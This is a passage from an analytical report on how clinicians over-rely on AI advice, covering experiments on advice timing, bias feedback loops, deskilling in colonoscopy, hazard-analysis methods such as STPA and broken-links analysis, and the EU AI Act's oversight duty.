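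*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a second experiment by the same group, suggests that the timing of the AI's advice matters. Seventeen people did the drone task with a fast AI that answered immediately and a slow one that took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds. When the AI was wrong, individuals scored 50.2% with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. Simulated teams of eight, whose votes the researchers weighted by response time, scored 74.1% with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one.

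The researchers conclude that fast advice produces blind compliance, while slow advice gives people time to form their own view. This is plausible and agrees with some of the evidence on answering first, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The fast AI was right 78% of the time and the slow one 90%, so they differed in accuracy as well as speed. The slow AI was wrong in only about 15 of its 150 trials, which makes a score of 100% less impressive. The researchers also describe the method inconsistently, stating in one place that every block was dimly lit and in another that half were not.

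The score of 100% may also have come from giving more weight to people whom the AI hadn't yet influenced. A simple majority of eight independent people, each right 61.1% of the time, would be right in only about 73% of trials, so response times must have added a lot of information. Some participants may have answered before the slow AI's mark appeared, and if the weighting favoured quick answers, it would have favoured them.

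The more than 11.7 million simulated decisions come from recombining the same 17 people. There are 24,310 ways to choose eight of them, and two such teams share nearly four members on average. The researchers argue that so many decisions give them a high degree of statistical confidence, but the results are precise only for these participants and can't show how much another 17 people would differ.

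On a ward, it is safest for a second opinion to include some evidence that the AI hasn't selected. The second doctor could examine the patient and write down her view before reading the AI's summary. Otherwise the record will show that two doctors agreed, but not that both had read the same incomplete summary.

### Bias that passes from people to AI and back

AI systems often learn from human judgments, and people then learn from the AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested what happens to a small bias as it passes from people to an AI and back. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

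The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. Next, new participants gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs.

| | Share of "more sad" answers |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people before they saw the AI's answers | 49.9% |
| New people while working with the AI | 56.3% |
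| The same people in their last block of trials | 61.4% |

The last two rows include only the answers people gave before seeing what the AI had said about that group of faces. People had therefore learned the AI's bias and applied it to new cases, rather than accepting a wrong answer on a particular case. A reviewer who checked only whether people changed their answers to match the AI's would have missed most of this effect.

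The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If 53% of the answers are "more sad" and nothing else predicts them, the model is most accurate when it always answers "more sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random labels with the same small bias. It then called every group "more sad". When they trained it on accurate labels with the same bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it.

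The same procedure with people in place of the AI didn't increase the bias. People who believed that the AI's answers came from another person picked up less of the bias, which suggests that the AI's reputation also mattered. Working with an accurate AI improved people's judgments.

This is good evidence that each step can happen, but the experiment went round the loop only once. It didn't include training a second model on the answers of people who had worked with the first, so we don't know whether the bias would keep growing or level off. Judging the average mood of 12 faces in half a second is also unusually ambiguous, and people had little to learn from except the AI, whereas a doctor eventually gets some blood culture results.

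Suppose doctors on the ward diagnose urinary infections slightly too often in older patients with catheters, and the hospital trains its AI on their diagnoses. The AI might suggest this diagnosis even more often, and new doctors might learn to expect it. If their diagnoses then become training data for the next version, the hospital could mistake growing agreement between doctors and AI for growing accuracy. Training the AI on culture results where they exist would reduce the inconsistency that caused the problem in the experiment.

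### Losing skill

An AI system can also affect how well people work without it. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI may be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people then pay less attention and lose skills that are hard to regain. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark these growths on the screen.

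*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

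This would be a serious loss, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients, the season or something else over those months could explain part of the drop. Even if AI caused it, the doctors may have just searched less carefully because they had become used to having help, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill, and the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution in interpreting the result. A later, more informative trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

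| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. After the researchers removed the AI, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase.

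The trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Their rate before AI was 28.3%, so the interval is compatible with a rate after AI anywhere between about 23% and 31%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors gained around a year and a half of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

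The studies also differed in what they measured and in how the doctors used AI. Pedersen and colleagues ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, which a doctor who had become less careful might miss first. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether in the last phase, whereas the Polish centres used it routinely but still did some examinations without it. Switching back and forth may be harder than giving up the AI. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern, but they don't establish that using AI causes it.

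If doctors do lose skills on wards, the error chain suggests that the loss could do more harm before the recommendation than at the final review. If a doctor caught 50% of wrong recommendations instead of 70%, undetected error would rise from 11.5% to 13.4%. But a doctor who has stopped reading original records may also lose the ability to notice that a haemoglobin result is missing, and these earlier errors already outnumber the later ones.

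A hospital could ask doctors to do some of their work without AI, to keep them in practice and to check whether their skills are declining. But if the AI helps, patients seen without it would get worse care. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors found a polyp in about eight fewer patients per 100 before they had AI than while using it. Simulated cases would avoid this harm, but doctors may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

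## Using information-flow models to find risks before harm occurs

A hospital can find out before an allergic patient is given penicillin that its AI can't read scanned letters. It can map the information that passes between the people, programs and records on the ward, then ask what would happen if each piece didn't serve its purpose. Safety engineers have several methods for this, but there is little evidence on how well they work, and none of them can show how often staff will rely on the AI too much.

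### Breaking one link at a time

A link is anything that carries information from one person, program or record to another. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. **List the links.** For each one, write down the sender, the receiver, the content, when the receiver needs it and which of the four stages it serves.
2. **Break each link in five ways.** The information can be missing, wrong, late, unread or believed too readily.
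3. **Trace the effect.** Follow it from one receiver to the next until somebody stops the error or it reaches the patient.
4. **Ask who could notice, and how.** A person counts as a safeguard only if they have a source of information that doesn't depend on the broken link.
5. **Change the design and start again.** A new safeguard adds new links, which can also break.

The next two tables apply the first two steps to four links in the care of the woman in bed 12.

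| Link | Sender and receiver | Content | When the receiver needs it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Sepsis program to nurse | Bed 12 has a high risk score | Within minutes | Perception |
| Summary | Summary program to doctor | The facts that matter for diagnosis and treatment | Before she settles on a diagnosis | Knowledge |
| Recommendation | AI to doctor | Cultures, fluids and a penicillin antibiotic | While she is choosing a treatment | Decision |
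| Order | Ordering system to nurse | Drug, dose, route and time | Before she prepares the drug | Action |

| Break | Alert | Summary | Recommendation | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The program is offline | The allergy letter is left out | The doctor gets no suggestion | The order never leaves the queue |
| Wrong | Bleeding has caused the high score | It lists another patient's allergies | It treats sepsis, but she is bleeding | The dose is ten times too high |
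| Late | Her blood pressure has already collapsed | It predates the latest blood results | She has already had another antibiotic | It arrives an hour after the signature |
| Unread | The nurse dismisses it as another false alarm | The doctor reads only the first line | The doctor clicks past it | The nurse works from a spoken instruction |
| Believed too readily | The nurse looks only for infection | The doctor assumes there are no allergies | The doctor never considers bleeding | The nurse assumes the doctor has checked for allergies |

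If the alert is missing, the nurse can still notice the problem on her regular round, provided she takes the readings herself. If she copies them from a bedside monitor that also sends data to the sepsis program, a fault in the monitor will give both her and the program wrong readings.

If the summary is incomplete, the AI recommends penicillin because it has no record of an allergy, and the order goes out. The ordering system's own allergy check reads the same empty field in the record and finds nothing. The hospital's three apparent safeguards all depend on one source. The woman and her daughter are independent sources, but sepsis often causes confusion, so the woman may be unable to answer when the antibiotic is most urgent, and her daughter is probably asleep at home. It would be safer to ask about allergies on admission and have somebody read any scanned letters then.

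If the recommendation is wrong because the woman is bleeding, the nurse might find out from the soaked dressing. The laboratory also has her haemoglobin result. If the laboratory had to telephone the ward whenever a patient's haemoglobin fell by more than 20 grams per litre in a day, the result would reach the doctor without going through the AI.

A nurse who knows the usual dose could spot an order for ten times as much. It is harder to notice that no one has asked about allergies when the nurse assumes the doctor has asked and the doctor assumes the nurse will, because the order itself gives neither of them a reason to doubt it.

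The fifth step matters because safeguards can do harm. The hospital could block every penicillin order until somebody confirms the patient's allergies, as suggested earlier, but that confirmation is also a link in the information flow. If it arrives late, a septic patient without an allergy waits for her antibiotic, so the hospital would need either a safe alternative drug or a way to override the block.

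A real ward has many more links. Thirty links that can each break in five ways give 150 questions, which a small group could work through in a few days. If two links break at once, there are 10,875 combinations. Analysts can't examine them all, so they should start with pairs of links that share a source, which are the most likely to fail together.

### Broken-links analysis

The procedure extends a method that Stanton and Harvey (2017), in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, tried on a Royal Navy exercise. They treat accidents as failures to pass on information rather than as human errors. For example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving harbour without anyone telling the bridge that its bow doors were open.

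In the exercise, Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles, so that a frigate's crew can practise defending the ship. The jets have no radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the sea very accurately. Stanton and Harvey drew three networks of the exercise:

- a social network of seven "agents", including the pilot, the regulator and the sea, with 19 links
- a task network of ten tasks, with 12 links
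- an information network of 25 items, such as altitude, near misses and safe boundaries

They combined the networks to see which items of information each social or task link should carry. Then they broke those 31 links one at a time and wrote down a risk and a remedy for each item that would not get through, which produced 137 risks. They didn't break the links between items of information, reasoning that information fails only when an agent or a task fails to pass it on.

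One link runs from the pilot to the duty holder, the person accountable for the risk to life. If that link breaks, the duty holder doesn't hear about near misses. The expert who described the exercise to Stanton and Harvey said that pilots interpret "near miss" differently and vary in what they report, so this risk was real.

The main example is a risk that moved from pilots to a ship's crew. After a Hawk jet hit the sea in 2000, the Navy raised the minimum flying height, and it raised it again when less experienced pilots joined. This made the pilots safer, but the higher-flying jets were less like the sea-skimming missiles they were imitating, so the frigate's crew got less realistic training and faced more risk. Hospitals should look for the same effect, because a program that takes attention away from low-scoring patients may put them at greater risk while making high-scoring patients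 safer.

The same effect already appears in Stanton and Harvey's account of the exercise's history, which they wrote from interviews and official documents, although they call it a discovery. The example shows that the method can represent a risk that moves, but not that it can find an unknown one. The figure of 137 is also a poor measure of how dangerous the exercise was, because it counts combinations of links and information. For instance, it counts the likelihood of a risk and its severity as separate items. Many of the remedies only restate the risk as an instruction. For example, the remedy for the risk that pilots might not report near misses is that they must report them.

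Stanton and Harvey based their networks mainly on one expert's account and had no recordings of what people said to each other. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether such an analysis is complete. The only failure they considered was information not being communicated. Overreliance usually happens when the information arrives and the receiver believes it, so the ward procedure also needs the other four kinds of break.

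### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of communication. According to *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013), like any other hazard analysis, it aims to identify how losses could happen so that people can prevent them. But it uses a different theory of accidents, in which an accident is a failure to keep a system within safe limits. Such a failure can happen even if every part works.

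Analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. On the ward, the loss might be a patient's death, and the hazard might be a drug she can't tolerate. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. They check each instruction for four ways it could be dangerous.

| How an instruction can be dangerous | "Give the antibiotic" at bed 12 |
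|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A septic patient goes untreated |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | An allergic patient receives penicillin |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse starts the drug before taking blood cultures, which may then miss the infection |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The infusion keeps running after a reaction has begun |

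Finally, analysts look for the causes of unsafe instructions. Whoever gives an instruction may misunderstand the situation because feedback is missing, late or misleading. The doctor prescribes penicillin because she sees no allergy on her screen and believes the patient has none. Analysts also check what information the AI lacks, since it too acts on an incomplete picture.

### Risks without a failed component

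The best-known older method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts list a system's components, the ways each can fail and the effects of each failure. On the ward, they might list the scanner, the summary program, the allergy check and the infusion pump. The scanner could jam, the program could crash and the pump could run too fast. These failures are worth knowing about, but the list would miss the unread allergy letter, because every component works as designed in that case.

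A broken-links analyst would find the letter by asking what information the summary needs from each document and what happens if that information doesn't arrive. An STPA analyst would work backwards from the dangerous instruction to the doctor's false belief. The methods should also reveal some different problems. Breaking links draws attention to people who hold useful information but give no instructions, such as the daughter, while STPA highlights the order and duration of actions. For example, the nurse could start the antibiotic before taking the cultures even if everyone had all the information they needed.

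A good FMEA analyst could still anticipate the letter's omission by listing "leaves out a relevant document" as a way the summary program could fail. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the newer methods find more risks in practice.

### How well the methods work

Some comparisons favour STPA. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods missed. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. (A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it.) But when Sulaman and colleagues compared analyses of the same forward collision avoidance system, FMEA and STPA gave similar results. Clark (2019) describes research, sponsored by the US electricity industry, which concluded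 that no single method was suitable for the hazards of digital control systems. Sandia National Laboratories responded by combining STPA with fault trees.

Case studies like these can't separate the effect of a method from the skill of the person using it. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme, has the same problem. Four analysts each applied a different method to a made-up workplace, and the researchers compared their results with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the most hits and the second-fewest false alarms, and came first overall. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have come first because its analyst was the best of the four.

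A better test has the same people use a method repeatedly. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) did this with STPA, broken-links analysis and Net-HARMS in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. They measured whether analysts reached the same results the second time and how well those results matched a reference analysis. All three methods scored only weak to moderate on both measures. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Stanton helped develop broken-links analysis, so he had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more convincing.

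Much of the evidence on agreement between different analysts comes from investigations of accidents that have already happened. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, again found weak to moderate agreement among 30 expert analysts. The best results came from a method based on the same theory as STPA. Predicting accidents is probably harder than investigating them, since an investigator already knows the outcome.

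Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that people using Net-HARMS did poorly as individuals but much better when the researchers pooled their analyses. We would expect this if people miss different hazards. If each analyst finds 40% of the hazards, independently of the others, three analysts will together find about 78%. They will find fewer if they tend to miss the same ones, so a ward's team of analysts should include a nurse, a pharmacist and somebody from the records office instead of three safety engineers.

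Dallat and Salmon also found that some of the participants' "false alarms" might be credible risks. This makes all the accuracy figures less certain, because such studies usually use another analysis as the benchmark, so an analyst who finds a danger that the experts overlooked gets a lower score.

Comparing predictions with real incidents would be more informative. Analysts would receive a description of a system as it was before an accident, without knowing what happened, and researchers would check whether the accident was on their list of predicted risks. Nuclear engineers have tried a blind test of STPA on the controls of an emergency cooling pump that had malfunctioned without any component failing, but a single case can't give a detection rate. Retrospective studies are much weaker evidence. Stanton and Harvey cite one of the 1989 Kegworth air crash, in which the pilots shut down the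 wrong engine. The analysts found a broken link between the engine vibration indicator and the pilots, but they already knew which link to look at.

A hospital can reasonably use these methods to find dangers to fix or test, but it should not treat a finished list as evidence that it has found most of the dangers. This applies especially to language models, since the comparisons above mainly concern cars, nuclear plants and manual work.

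### Why a diagram gives no error rate

A diagram of the ward can show that the doctor sees the AI's order before she has seen the allergy letter, so overreliance is possible there. How often it happens depends on three numbers that aren't in the diagram:

Cases of overreliance = cases × share where the AI is wrong × share of those the doctor accepts × share of those she would have got right alone

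The next table uses invented numbers for two wards with identical software and identical diagrams.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders prepared by AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Orders that are wrong | 1% | 4% |
| Wrong orders that the doctor accepts | 20% | 75% |
| Accepted errors she would have avoided alone | 80% | 80% |
| Cases of overreliance | 16 | 240 |

Ward B might have more scanned letters and fewer doctors at night. Its rate is 15 times as high, but an analyst would draw the same links for both wards.

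Engineers have methods for estimating how often people make mistakes at particular tasks. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2025) describes several, but lists scarce data and continued dependence on expert judgment among the field's persistent limitations. An error rate for operators reading a control-room dial would be little better than a guess if applied to doctors approving AI-generated orders.

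The rate can also change when the AI changes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an update halves the share of wrong orders on ward B to 2%, and the doctors then accept 90% of them instead of 75%. Overreliance would fall from 240 cases to 144. The update would still be worthwhile, but it would prevent fewer errors than the hospital might expect from the AI's accuracy alone.

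### Testing people with good and bad AI

Measuring how often people accept wrong advice requires tests in which the AI is sometimes wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes such a test, which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant remotely monitored simulated patients in ten cases and rated their concern about each case from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

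All participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, both, or neither. The researchers chose cases in which the prediction ranged from correct to badly misleading.

Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. The university doesn't explain how the researchers calculated these percentages, but a drop of more than 100% is possible if they measured how far people were from the right answer. For example, a nurse who should rate her concern at 10 might give 7 without AI and 3 with a falsely reassuring prediction. Her error would grow from three points to seven, an increase of 133%.

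The AI's notes made little difference, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed the notes. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff will reject a wrong prediction just because the evidence against it is on the same screen.

These results don't show that the AI would do more harm than good. If we take the percentages at face value and weight them equally, a gain of 55% and a loss of 110% cancel out when one prediction in three is badly misleading, and few hospitals would buy a program that misleads so often. If a misleading prediction mattered ten times as much, because it could hide an emergency, the gain and loss would cancel out at about one in 21. The test does show how large the loss is, which an average over ordinary cases would obscure.

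The study can only partly predict what would happen on a ward. Most participants were students, and 12 nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people. With ten cases each, the results may depend on the particular patients. Participants also rated their concern instead of treating patients, and they couldn't go to the bedside to check on them. But the researchers' studies usually have only 20 to 30 participants, and they had good reason to test a range of AI performance instead of an average.

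Many published evaluations don't do this. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, 76 of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI reported positive outcomes. These results are encouraging for typical cases, but people can do better with AI on average and still do very badly when the AI is wrong. The National Academies committee found little research or guidance on testing human-AI teams at the limits of what the AI can do. It also described a program that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. There is even less evidence on AI agents. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, another 2026 review, found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

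A link analysis can help choose the test cases. Montes (2015), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, criticised product tests for isolating components to measure their reliability, and used STPA to plan tests instead. On the ward, each cell in the table of breaks could be tested with a simulated patient. One would have an allergy recorded only in a letter, another would be bleeding with a high sepsis score, and a third would get worse while the sepsis program was offline. Some doctors would judge the same cases without AI, so the hospital could distinguish overreliance from mistakes doctors would have made anyway.

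Estimating the share of doctors who accept a particular kind of wrong order to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 90 to 100 independent responses. Showing 20 doctors five versions of the same wrong order would not give 100 independent responses, because the doctors would soon learn to look for it. One hospital may have too few doctors, in which case several hospitals with the same software would have to combine their results.

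### A taxonomy and a military experiment

We can judge other work on these risks by asking whether it helps find a specific danger before harm occurs, whether it measures how often that danger affects people, and what evidence would prove the work wrong.

In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) sort the risks of working with AI into six groups: misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear accountability, loss of skill, conflicting goals, and anxiety about technology. They draw on research from fields such as journalism, education, health care and defence. They also place the risks in four phases, from dividing up the work to adopting AI over the long term, and describe how one risk can lead to another. For example, if nobody has clear authority over a decision, people may start to monitor passively, lose track of the situation and then miss a failure.

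This is a useful reminder that fixing one problem can worsen another, but it wouldn't help a hospital find the allergy letter. The groups describe the condition of people and organisations, not which information fails to reach whom. After an accident, an investigator could classify the case as misplaced trust, unclear accountability or mental overload, which makes the scheme easy to apply and hard to refute. Ahmed and colleagues call it conceptual and leave testing to future research.

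Some of the proposed chains can be tested, such as the one in which detailed explanations overload people, who then rely on the AI more. Morey and colleagues' results give this chain little support, because their AI's notes hardly affected people's judgments. But the notes may have been too short to overload anyone.

Kahn and colleagues' experiment measures how people respond to advice. It compares 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Because some people had a human adviser, the researchers could check whether advice has more influence when it comes from a machine.

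The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point selects its cadets, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey. The cadets were in the United States, while the public sample came from nine countries and did the experiment earlier, when people may have known less about AI.

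The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the two groups differed, but weak evidence that training caused the difference. We also can't estimate a rate for real operations from it, because the cadets were students answering a survey of about 12 minutes and risked nothing by being wrong. A hospital could learn more from the design than from the results if it gave its own staff the same advice from a program and from a colleague.

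### The duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will soon require companies to address automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Under Article 14, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many medical uses, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

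This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as programs that prioritise emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products already under EU safety law. A sepsis program that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

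The wording requires awareness, which is a weak requirement given the evidence. Warnings did not stop biased writing suggestions from shifting people's opinions, and developers who knew of security incidents were no more careful about approving an agent's actions. A provider might meet the duty with an on-screen warning and a training slide, but a hospital would still not know what share of doctors accept a wrong order. Article 14 sets no maximum for that share and doesn't explicitly require anybody to measure it. But it does require effective oversight, and results from tests in which the AI was wrong would be much better evidence of that than a warning or a slide.
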